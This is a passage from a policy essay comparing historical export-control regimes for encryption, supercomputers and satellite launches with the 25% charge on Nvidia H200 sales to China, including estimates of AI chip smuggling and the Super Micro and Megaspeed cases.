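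For stronger products, the decision depended on the customer. The State Department generally granted licences for sales to banks and to companies under US control, although the regulations did not fully describe this practice. The supplier had to write the limits on end use into its contract with the foreign buyer, and could face penalties if it did not take reasonable steps to enforce them. The Council called the ways of enforcing these limits abroad "cumbersome, uncertain, and slow". A chip designer has no such duty to impose and enforce limits after an ordinary resale through a distributor.

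### The 1996 bargain

In November 1996 the President set the terms for moving control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The White House (1996) explained that more people were using encryption for legitimate private purposes and that the market mattered to the US economy. *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), the executive order, allowed export controls that promoted key recovery. In a key recovery system, somebody keeps a spare copy of the key, or the information needed to rebuild it, and officials with legal authority can obtain either one without the user's knowledge.

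The move took effect on 30 December. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept only encryption designed or adapted for military use on the weapons list. The new terms for everything else appeared in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). (The bureau is now BIS.)

| Product | What the supplier had to do | Sales reports |
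|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Pass a one-time review | None specific to encryption |
| 56-bit products without key recovery | Pass a one-time review, submit a plan for key recovery products, and show progress every six months | Twice a year |
| Products with key recovery | Pass a one-time review and, in most cases, name an approved agent to hold the keys | Twice a year |
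| Other encryption products | Apply for a licence, which officials considered case by case | If the licence required them |

The offer on 56-bit products lasted for two years, until the end of 1998. A manufacturer had to send the bureau a letter from its senior managers describing its plans, with milestones, to develop, produce or market products with key recovery. The bureau then reviewed the strength of the 56-bit product and decided within 15 days. If it approved, the manufacturer could export the product without individual licences to every country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

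Permission lasted only six months at a time, and the company's distributors lost theirs on the same day it did. To renew, the company had to report progress on its milestones, so the bureau could end the arrangement by finding that progress unsatisfactory, without proving a violation. BIS, by contrast, has to act to end an H200 licence early.

The encryption in a key recovery product had to stay inoperable until officials could recover the key, and the encrypted output had to identify the agent that held the key. The agent had to supply the key within two hours of a lawful request, keep records for the bureau to audit, and vouch for its staff, who needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a favourable credit check. A customer could act as its own agent if the bureau approved.

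Lotus had already made a different concession in 1996 to export its Notes software. The international version used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, in a form only the agency could read. This left the NSA with 40 bits to search for, about one 17-millionth of the work anyone else would face.

### Whether companies paid for permission

Companies that made or exported munitions, including encryption, paid the State Department a registration fee. The fee was $250 from 1985 until 1997, according to the fee history compiled by the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Even companies that made encryption software only for the US market had to register.

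In May 1997 the registration fee rose to $600 a year. The Department of State's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1997) explained that the increase would match the fee to the cost of running the registration system. Commercial encryption had left the weapons list five months earlier, so a company that made nothing else on the list never had to pay the higher fee.

The registration fee was a flat $250 charge for administration. On hypothetical exports of $10 million, it would be 0.0025% of sales, whereas a 25% revenue share would be $2.5 million. Under the US Code (1995), the department could spend the fees credited to its account only on computer systems and on contract staff to help evaluate applications, speed up decisions and improve the monitoring of licence holders. The registration fee therefore partly funded monitoring, which the tariff on AI chips does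 not.

The fee has since become more closely tied to the department's work. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2008) set a basic fee of $2,250 and charged busy exporters $250 for each application beyond ten. If a company's fee came to more than 3% of the value of its applications, the department reduced it to 3% of that value or $2,750, whichever was greater. This percentage was not a revenue share, because it could only lower the fee. For example, a company with 12 applications worth $100,000 in total owed $3,000 instead of $3,250.

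Since 2025 the minimum fee has been $3,000, and the busiest exporters pay $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval beyond five. A company with 20 approvals therefore pays $20,500, regardless of the goods' value. Holland & Knight put the resulting funding for the licensing office at $67.2 million a year.

The Commerce Department's rule of December 1996 set no fee for exporting encryption and no charge based on sales. The dual-use law of the time restricted application fees, as ECRA does now. In return for permission to export, companies had to offer a weaker or modified product and file reports. The bureau estimated that the paperwork would take 40 hours for a key recovery plan and 8 hours for each progress report. Developing the key recovery product presumably cost companies far more than the paperwork.

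### What officials could monitor

Officials learned most about the product. For the fastest review of 40-bit software, the bureau gave the company a sample text and a key, and the company encrypted the text and returned the result to prove that its program used the approved method. Like the laboratory test of the H200, this test confirmed what the product could do but gave officials no information about its users.

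The second kind of monitoring term limited who could buy. Some licences let a company sell unlimited quantities, but only in a stated territory and to stated classes of end user. Such a licence could also require the company to report each item, its quantity and value, and the end user's name and address.

Companies that used the 56-bit offer, or exported key recovery products on similar terms, had to report their sales by 1 March and 1 September each year. They listed quantities, countries and ultimate consignees, but had to name specific end users only "if available", so a company that sold boxed software through shops could leave out the people who used it. Even a complete report would have shown only who received the program. The published H200 terms, however, include no regular duty to report sales at all.

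Exports over the Internet were harder to control. The bureau treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the site took precautions. A site could comply by checking that the computer requesting the file had a US address, warning the user about the export rules and making the user acknowledge them. A foreigner could get around the address check by downloading the file through a computer in the United States.

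Parts of this system remain, though BIS no longer asks for key recovery and companies can export most encryption products without an individual licence. For more sensitive products, such as high-capacity network equipment, a company must still submit technical details for review and report its sales twice a year. Some of these products need a licence if the customer is a government outside a list of mostly allied countries. Companies classify many ordinary products themselves and send BIS a list of them once a year.

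### Why copies are harder to follow than chips

If a data centre secretly passes 50 of its 1,000 licensed chips to an army, an inspector with a reliable list can find that they are missing. But a bank with 1,000 licensed copies of an encryption program can make 50 more for the same army and still have the original 1,000, so an inspector could examine every one of them without finding anything wrong.

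The supplier has little more chance of noticing the copying, because its sales records count only the copies it sold. It also cannot limit the damage by selling less, because, as the Council pointed out, a single program taken abroad can be copied perfectly without limit. By contrast, a smuggler who wants 10,000 chips has to obtain all 10,000. The Council thought the government could control encryption hardware about as well as traditional munitions, and suppliers of other hardware accepted much closer supervision of their customers.

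A software company can make its program contact a server before it runs, but a skilled user can remove that check. Encryption also hides customers' activity by design, so a product that let its supplier read their messages to check for misuse would be defective.

Source code was even harder to contain, because the 1996 rule controlled its export on disk but not in a printed book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of the source code for PGP, a popular American encryption program, and rebuilt the software.

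Key recovery addressed the problem of copying. If every copy had a recoverable key, officials could identify a suspect by other means and then ask for the key, without needing the supplier to know who was using the program. But this worked only if the suspect chose a product with key recovery. The Council noted that major powers used encryption they had developed themselves, which export controls could not affect. A survey by Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones.

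### Effects on products and sales

The Council's study appeared before the December 1996 rule, so its evidence comes from the years when encryption was a munition. It found that export controls had weakened encryption in products sold inside the United States, where the law set no limit on its strength. Maintaining and supporting two versions of a program cost money, and about half of the US information technology industry's sales went to foreign customers. Companies therefore often sold everyone the version they could export.

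Netscape put only the weaker, exportable encryption in the downloadable version of its web browser. The boxed version for American customers had much stronger encryption, but far more Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American users could replace but often would not.

Some suppliers removed more than the rules required. One company took all cryptography out of a product, including user authentication features that would have qualified for lighter controls. Others avoided designs that let a customer swap one encryption module for another. Companies also changed products during informal talks with the NSA before applying for licences. Officials could then cite high approval rates and decisions within a few weeks, but these figures left out the months of negotiation and the products that companies never submitted.

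The effect on sales is much less certain. One company told the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell 56-bit encryption to a foreign firm. The association cited a survey that put the industry's known losses in 1993 at $160 million. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. National security officials thought such figures were considerably overstated. The Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the lowest estimate significant, at a few hundred million dollars a year.

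Lost sales also weaken a supplier's reason to check end use. In the earlier chip example, losing a third of lawful sales would weaken that reason as much as a 25% revenue share that is not paid on diverted chips. Few encryption companies can have lost that much, but a concession in the product may still cost the supplier as much as a payment.

The controls achieved some of what the government wanted. The Council concluded that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American companies dominated the software market and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose programs. It could not separate this effect from that of customers' lack of interest in security. The Federal Bureau of Investigation told the Council that the controls might also have slowed the spread of encryption within the United States.

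The available complaints may understate companies' discontent. Several companies criticised the policy only in confidence because they feared officials would treat their next licence application less favourably. Nvidia has a similar reason not to challenge the chip tariff in court.

### Why the policy ended

The National Research Council had recommended that the government promote the widespread use of cryptography. The 1996 bargain only partly did this, because it allowed exports of stronger cryptography in return for key recovery, a feature that few customers wanted. A company may want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee leaves or forgets a password, but it has much less use for a spare key to a conversation that has already ended. Foreign customers also had good reason to distrust a key that American officials could obtain.

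The 56-bit export licences that the government offered also became less valuable. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Customers now had reason to want longer keys, which the licences did not cover. When the offer expired at the end of 1998, the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products.

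Foreign competition added to the pressure. Clinton's order let officials refuse an export even when a similar foreign product was available, but customers could still buy the foreign product. Other governments declined to make key recovery a shared condition for exports. More than half the members of the US House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

Court rulings were also beginning to threaten the export controls. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel also sided with him, although the full court later withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case.

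The administration announced a new approach in September 1999, and it took effect in January 2000. According to *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, the approach was based on a technical review before sale, simpler reports after export, and government review of strong encryption for foreign governments. It allowed companies to sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad. It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, but key recovery had failed commercially before the courts or Congress forced the government to abandon it.

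### Crypto AG

In a very different arrangement, the US Central Intelligence Agency and West Germany's intelligence service jointly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970, according to secret internal histories reported in 2020 by *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF. The agencies shared the profits from selling machines to more than 120 countries, and many of the machines were rigged so that the agencies could read the messages. The German service left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

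The agencies earned their money as secret owners rather than as licensing officials, and customers did not know the machines had a hidden weakness. Each sale brought in profit and intelligence, so the owners had a strong incentive to sell more. With AI chips, by contrast, extra sales bring the government more money but also a greater risk of misuse. Despite the owners' incentive to sell, the Soviet Union and China, the two countries whose messages Washington most wanted to read, never bought Crypto AG's machines.

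## Supercomputer and satellite licences that required monitors

Supercomputers of the 1980s were room-sized and depended on their makers' engineers for repairs and spare parts, so the US government could ask suppliers to monitor their customers for years after a sale. It could hardly ask the same of a company selling boxed software. When American satellites were launched on foreign rockets, the government did the monitoring itself and, from late 1998, charged the exporter for it.

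### What a safeguard plan contained

The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* notes that commercial supercomputers can also simulate nuclear tests, help produce chemical and biological weapons, and support military command. Licences for riskier countries therefore came with a security safeguard plan, which the customer signed and the customer's government certified. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 conditions that US officials could choose from. Fewer conditions usually applied to banks, insurers and reservation systems.

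Under the full list, the customer's security staff supervised the computer around the clock, guided by supplier representatives who were on site or readily available. The staff read the usage logs every day, could stop a running program to inspect its output, and could refuse anyone a password. Only the supplier could maintain the computer, and it kept the spare parts out of the customer's reach.

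The plan also controlled what the computer ran. A scientist who wanted to run a new program first had to show that its purpose fitted the licence, and could then write and test it in a development mode, where the guards could inspect it. Before the program could run with the machine's full resources, the guards and the supplier's representatives had to certify it, and after that nobody could change it without their approval. The operating system recorded how each certified program behaved, so a weather model that began to run like a weapons simulation might stand out. The licence could also cap the processor time used each month.

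None of the 36 conditions required a payment to the US government. The supplier and the customer each paid their own staff, and the customer might also have to pay an independent consultant to audit it every quarter. Both governments had to approve the consultant, which gave some protection against a customer hiring a lenient one. The Bureau estimated that the paperwork would take five minutes per log and 30 minutes per monthly report, but this estimate did not include the monitors' wages.

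### The Cray at India's weather centre

In 1988 India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting chose a Cray X-MP/14 for its forecasts, according to the centre's history (NCMRWF). The machine had one processor and four million words of memory, or about 32 megabytes. The centre dedicated it on 25 March 1989.

Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* describes India's Cray as a computer of limited power that the United States "grudgingly sold" under strict conditions and kept under direct American security until 1994. India was developing missiles and had tested a nuclear device in 1974, so officials had reason to worry about who else might want to use it.

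The restrictions seem to have had some effect. Cray officials later pointed to Indian press reports from 1992 that aeronautical engineers had tried to use the computer for urgent calculations and had been refused. The reports treated this as American highhandedness, but the plan was meant to keep such people away. The episode is evidence only about users who asked openly, and gives little indication of whether the guards would have caught an authorised meteorologist running somebody else's program.

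The weather centre was also unusually easy to monitor, because it had one main job and ran similar forecasts every day. A university has many departments running different programs, so the 1996 list added a panel of experts to review each request. A Chinese cloud company with 40 tenants would be even harder to monitor, because the tenants may not want the supplier's staff reading their code.

A good record at one site did not guarantee another sale. *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints a March 1993 news story by Stuart Auerbach about a second Cray, worth $10 million, that sat unwanted in the company's Wisconsin factory after fears about nuclear weapons ended the deal. Cray had argued that the sale included enough safeguards to keep the machine away from weapons research, and no one had found a diversion.

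### Who checked that suppliers were watching

In January 1996 the government relaxed the controls and left more of the screening to suppliers. It sorted countries into four tiers and measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For tier 3, which included China, India and Russia, a supplier could sell a civilian customer a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS, a powerful machine at the time, without a licence. Computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress.

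Commerce Department officials told GAO that exporters were ultimately responsible for monitoring the safeguard plans for computers that still needed a licence. The officials might have reviewed usage logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, although the plans could allow for both. Nobody in the government, therefore, routinely checked whether suppliers were monitoring their customers.

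Under that arrangement, the supplier had to report any possible violation immediately, even though it could lose the licence, the right to ship spare parts, or later licences for parts over a violation.

Suppliers' screening soon failed in Russia, where a nuclear weapons laboratory illegally received 17 American computers. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count.

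### The duty to visit every computer

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) put it into effect. A supplier had to notify the Bureau before selling a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Other departments then had about ten days to object, and if any of them did, the sale needed a licence. Within 30 days of shipping, the supplier had to report the customer's name and address and the computer's model or serial number.

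Section 1213 of the act required the Commerce Department to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a tier 3 country, whether or not the export had needed a licence. Two agents typically toured a country or region for two or three weeks. They noted serial numbers, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of military ownership or security too strict for a commercial site.

In the first year, Commerce completed visits to 104 of 390 computers, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The Chinese results account for most of the shortfall:

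| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |

Congress could order American officials to inspect every computer, but they needed China's permission to visit. China had allowed no such visits before an arrangement of June 1998, and it would not let inspectors see the 105 computers that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived after the arrangement but without the Chinese end-user certificate it called for, because US rules did not yet require suppliers to obtain one.

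Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable. A further check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The visits could therefore catch a physical diversion, but they were much less able to detect how a computer was being used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories had told GAO that users could easily hide what a computer was doing, and that finding out would take costly and intrusive work by experts.

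The advance notices probably achieved more, because they gave officials a chance to stop a sale before the computer left the country. Between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies reviewed 938 proposed sales and objected to 101. Of those, the government approved 16, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked them. Some of the 79 would have failed anyway because the customer cancelled, and some suppliers substituted a computer too weak to need a licence.

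The separate regime faded as ordinary computers got faster. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a new measure of performance and removed the section of the regulations on high-performance computers. The safeguard plan survived as part of the licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives a standard version, in which the customer keeps two years of usage logs, allows no remote computing without permission, and admits US inspectors on short notice. But for most commercial customers, the plan required only their own certification.

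In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still required a plan for high-performance computers going to tier 3 countries. It is unclear whether BIS applies this requirement to H200 servers. If it does, buyers of those servers have promised to keep logs and admit inspectors, which the H200 rule does not require.

### What GAO found in 2004

Visits are useful only if inspectors check the right things. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) examined post-shipment verification for all dual-use goods, not only computers. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licences for "countries of concern" such as China, India and Russia. It attached conditions to 99% of these licences and completed 428 post-shipment checks, equal to about 6% of the number of licences.

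Many of those checks did not cover the licence conditions. The auditors contacted 25 companies that had received visits, and nine said the officials had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. Some Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale, and one produced its sales contract when the auditors asked to see the conditions.

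The ratings were also generous. Inspectors made 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office instead of the user's, and rated 57 of these favourable. They gave 62 favourable ratings without seeing the item. In one case, a Russian company had bought thermal cameras for demonstrations. All but one were elsewhere when the agents arrived, and the agents accepted the company's account of where they were. The overall favourable rate of 82% is therefore weak evidence that buyers were following the rules.

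Better preparation could help, since most of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics or telecommunications, which made up much of their work. In February 2003, a team of government engineers spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools, then examined the tools in China and established that the company had complied. About two-thirds of the agents found computers fairly easy to assess, though a weapons program disguised as ordinary research would presumably be harder.

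An unfavourable check had few consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide, but they could still receive licensed goods. Commerce officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with one of these checks. One senior official said that an unfavourable check was the opinion of two individuals and carried less weight than a decision agreed by several departments.

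The department disputed GAO's conclusion that the visits gave only limited assurance. It argued that GAO had overstated the visits' role in enforcing conditions and understated their value for later licensing decisions. GAO replied that Commerce had called the visits the first line of defence after export in its own guidance. GAO accepted that the visits might deter some diversion, and that counts of violations found would not capture this effect.

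The earlier model of a supplier's choice suggests that these visits alone would have done little to deter a supplier. Suppose every visit exposed any diversion, officials had no other source of information, and they could hold the supplier responsible in a quarter of cases. A 5.6% chance of a visit would then mean a 1.4% chance of punishment. In the chip example, even free checks were unprofitable for the supplier unless that chance exceeded 3.1%. The real chance may have been higher because Commerce aimed its visits at the riskiest goods and also received tips, but many visits would have missed a diversion, which would have lowered it.

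Commerce accepted the recommendation that exporters tell end users about the conditions in writing. That duty is now in the export regulations.

### Monitors at satellite launches

In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets. The satellites could be kept under guard until launch, so the main danger was that the companies' engineers might give their Chinese hosts technical advice. Space rockets have much in common with ballistic missiles, and advice that makes a rocket more reliable can also improve a missile.

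Two failed launches illustrated the danger. A Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by Hughes failed in January 1995, and one carrying a satellite built by Loral failed in February 1996. Both companies took part in reviews of the failures. At least three classified studies reportedly found that US national security had been harmed, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

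U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522* returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999, which put them under the State Department's stricter licensing. For each licensed foreign launch, section 1514 required the Defense Department to monitor "all aspects", from technical discussions during design to the return of equipment. If the launch failed, the company needed a separate licence to join the investigation, and monitors had to follow the investigation too. Launches in NATO countries and major allies, or by their nationals, were exempt.

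The exporter had to notify the department before every meeting with the foreign launch company and certify after the launch that it had done so. This gave the monitors a list of meetings to attend. An H200 supplier has no comparable duty to report when a Chinese data centre takes on a new tenant.

Whoever received the monitoring had to reimburse its full cost. The money went to the appropriations that paid for the monitors, so more launches could support more monitoring. The payment depended on the work done, as the Supreme Court's test for a user fee requires. Suppose two monitors were on duty at all times for 60 days, in three shifts, at $1,000 per person per day. The exporter would owe $360,000, whatever the satellite was worth. (The figures are invented.)

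The same act let the State Department keep all the registration fees it collected from arms exporters. Before that, it could keep only $700,000 a year.

Congress was evidently concerned about staffing, because it returned to the issue a year later. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1409* required enough monitors to cover a launch campaign 24 hours a day, seven days a week. It also required the department to keep the same monitors on a campaign, as far as possible, from the marketing of the satellite to any failure investigation, and to make the job an attractive career. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 106-65, National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2000, Section 1404* required the department and the exporter to jointly prepare the plan for protecting technology, which the department previously only had to approve.

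The act required annual reports to Congress on the monitoring, but there is little evidence of how well the new system worked in China, because American companies stopped sending satellites there for launch after 1999. The system still applied to launches in other countries outside the exemption, such as Russia.

Monitoring data centres this way would cost more than monitoring satellite launches, because a data centre runs for years, much longer than a launch campaign. At the same invented rates, keeping two monitors on duty continuously for five years would cost about $11 million. That is 4.4% of the purchase price for a site with 10,000 H200s at $25,000 each, and less than a fifth of what a 25% charge on those chips would raise.

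### A charge on sales with no monitoring

The Defense Department once collected a payment that looked more like a revenue share. Companies selling products that the department had paid to develop owed it a "recoupment" charge towards the development cost. If development had cost $500 million and the department expected 1,000 sales (invented figures), the charge would be $500,000 per sale. The total rose with sales, but the department was recovering money it had already spent, whereas the US government did not pay Nvidia to develop the H200 in return for a share of revenue. The charge did not fund checks on what buyers did with the product. In 1992 George H. W. Bush's administration decided to end it on commercial sales to make American companies more competitive, though a similar charge remained in law for some government-to-government arms sales.

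### How the cases compare

| Arrangement | What any payment was based on | Who did the watching | What the supplier could lose over a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer safeguard plans | No payment to the government | The supplier, the customer's guards and sometimes a consultant | Its licence, spare-parts shipments and later licences, plus fines |
| Visits to computers after 1997 | No payment | US officials | Fines and licences, if an investigation followed |
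| Satellite launches after 1998 | The cost of monitoring | Defense Department monitors | Fines and licences under the stricter munitions law |
| Recoupment charges | Development costs and number of sales | Nobody under the charge | Nothing under the charge |
| H200 sales to China | 25% of the value declared at import | Mainly the Chinese buyer, with some BIS checks | Its licence, plus fines |

The satellite system is the only one of the five in which a payment funded monitoring. It also avoided two conflicts of interest. The exporter paid for the monitors but did not choose them, so they did not have to please it to be hired again. The monitors also worked for the government, so they could report a violation without the risk a supercomputer supplier would have faced of losing its own licence.

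The supercomputer supplier had a different advantage in its continuing leverage over the customer. A weather centre that broke its promises could lose the only engineers allowed to repair its machine. Nvidia has less leverage over a data centre and fewer reasons to be on site.

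## What suppliers have done in practice

Nvidia was already inspecting some customers' sites before the government charged for any licence. In 2024 a broker arranged a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, a chip restricted in China. The order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes this account from a press investigation and counts the chips as smuggled. Someone checking an installation would not necessarily ask who owned the servers.

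### Smuggling before the charge

The charge began in August 2025, so estimates for 2024 indicate how many chips got past suppliers and the government without it. In the best-known estimate, the Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

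The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, buy chips in bulk directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send some of them on. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

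Epoch AI, a research organisation, later estimated 169,000 chips for 2024, with a 90% range of 66,000 to 440,000. It combined two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, discounts the claims that may be false, and scales up for cases nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Epoch AI's estimate is not independent of the CNAS estimate, because it took much of its second method from CNAS.

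Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. By the end of 2025, the known allegations covered chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. If every allegation were true and outsiders had noticed 80% of the smuggling, the total would be about 350,000. If they had noticed 25%, it would be about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is between these totals because Epoch AI treats 25% as the most likely figure but discounts unproven allegations. It based the 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the known allegations.

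Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose by about two-thirds in 2025, to 280,000 chips. The charge probably did not cause the rise, because that year it applied only to chips that barely sold. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to tighter export controls, including the April ban on the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to buy from smugglers.

### What Nvidia said and what it counted

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2025, three months after agreeing to the 15% charge, he said Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". Both statements appear in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

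By then there was public evidence to the contrary. Gregory Allen had told a House committee in 2025 that journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. He also described how smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Inspectors who sampled data centres would find no diversion if the smugglers had prepared for the visit.

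Huang's account had changed by 3 December 2026, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He attributed the smuggling to a customer of a customer of Nvidia's customers and maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything.

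The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, shows how a supplier can count chips carefully and still miss a diversion. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 on its visits. Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed had deployed. That could be true and still leave about 50,000 imported chips unaccounted for, which might have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Both companies deny wrongdoing, and Huang says Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but is still investigating.

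Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit Megaspeed's data centres again. Eleven months later, it would not say whether it had done so, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

Nvidia had at least stopped selling to Megaspeed by then. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025 after inspectors had been unable to check some shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Huang said he learned of the listing only later. This was Nvidia's best-known refusal to sell to a customer, and it came two months before Nvidia agreed to pay any charge.

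### The Super Micro case

Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips and accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Prosecutors allege that from 2024 the three men arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, intending them for China (Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*). Brokers then allegedly forwarded the servers in unmarked boxes, and $510 million of them allegedly reached China in April and May 2025.

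Those two months came just before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for AI chips going to South-East Asia. BIS never enforced the rule. Liaw allegedly wrote to the buyer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" If the allegation is true, the prospect of having to apply for a licence made the sellers hurry but did not stop them.

The alleged scheme also involved deceiving inspectors, including Super Micro's own auditors. Prosecutors say the men staged non-working replicas of the missing servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto them. In December 2025, Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to see servers that were already in China. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. They recommend that inspectors verify the identity of the people who meet them, test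 whether the equipment works, and check the labels for tampering.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. No verdict appears to have been made public by early December. Chang is a fugitive. US investigators reportedly believe that some of the servers went to Alibaba, which BIS has approved to buy H200s. Alibaba denies receiving them.

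Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company cut ties with all three men, and after an independent review it said in August that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme (UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). If the allegations are true, Super Micro employed both the auditors and some of the people deceiving them, including a co-founder and board member, so spending more on audits might not have helped much.

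### Nvidia's new checks

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can estimate a chip's location from response times, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia presented it as an optional tool for keeping chips running properly. The feature was to come first to the newer Blackwell chips, not to the H200. Suspicions in China about backdoors could also discourage buyers there from installing it.

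An optional check mostly attracts customers with nothing to hide, but Nvidia later gave others a reason to join. By early November 2026, cloud companies in South-East Asia had to enrol their chips in the system, called Fleet Intelligence, to be official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferential access to chips, which is valuable when chips are scarce. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds" (Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

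Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so even if all the enrolled chips were powerful B200s, they would provide only about 1% of that computing power. The share should grow as the new requirement takes effect.

Another limit of the software is that customers do not have to share their chips' locations with Nvidia or the US government by default, according to Infobae. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the software sends basic data about each chip to an Nvidia-run platform, and customers use it to produce evidence for inspections. As with inspections, a missing chip would show up only in a comparison with shipping records.

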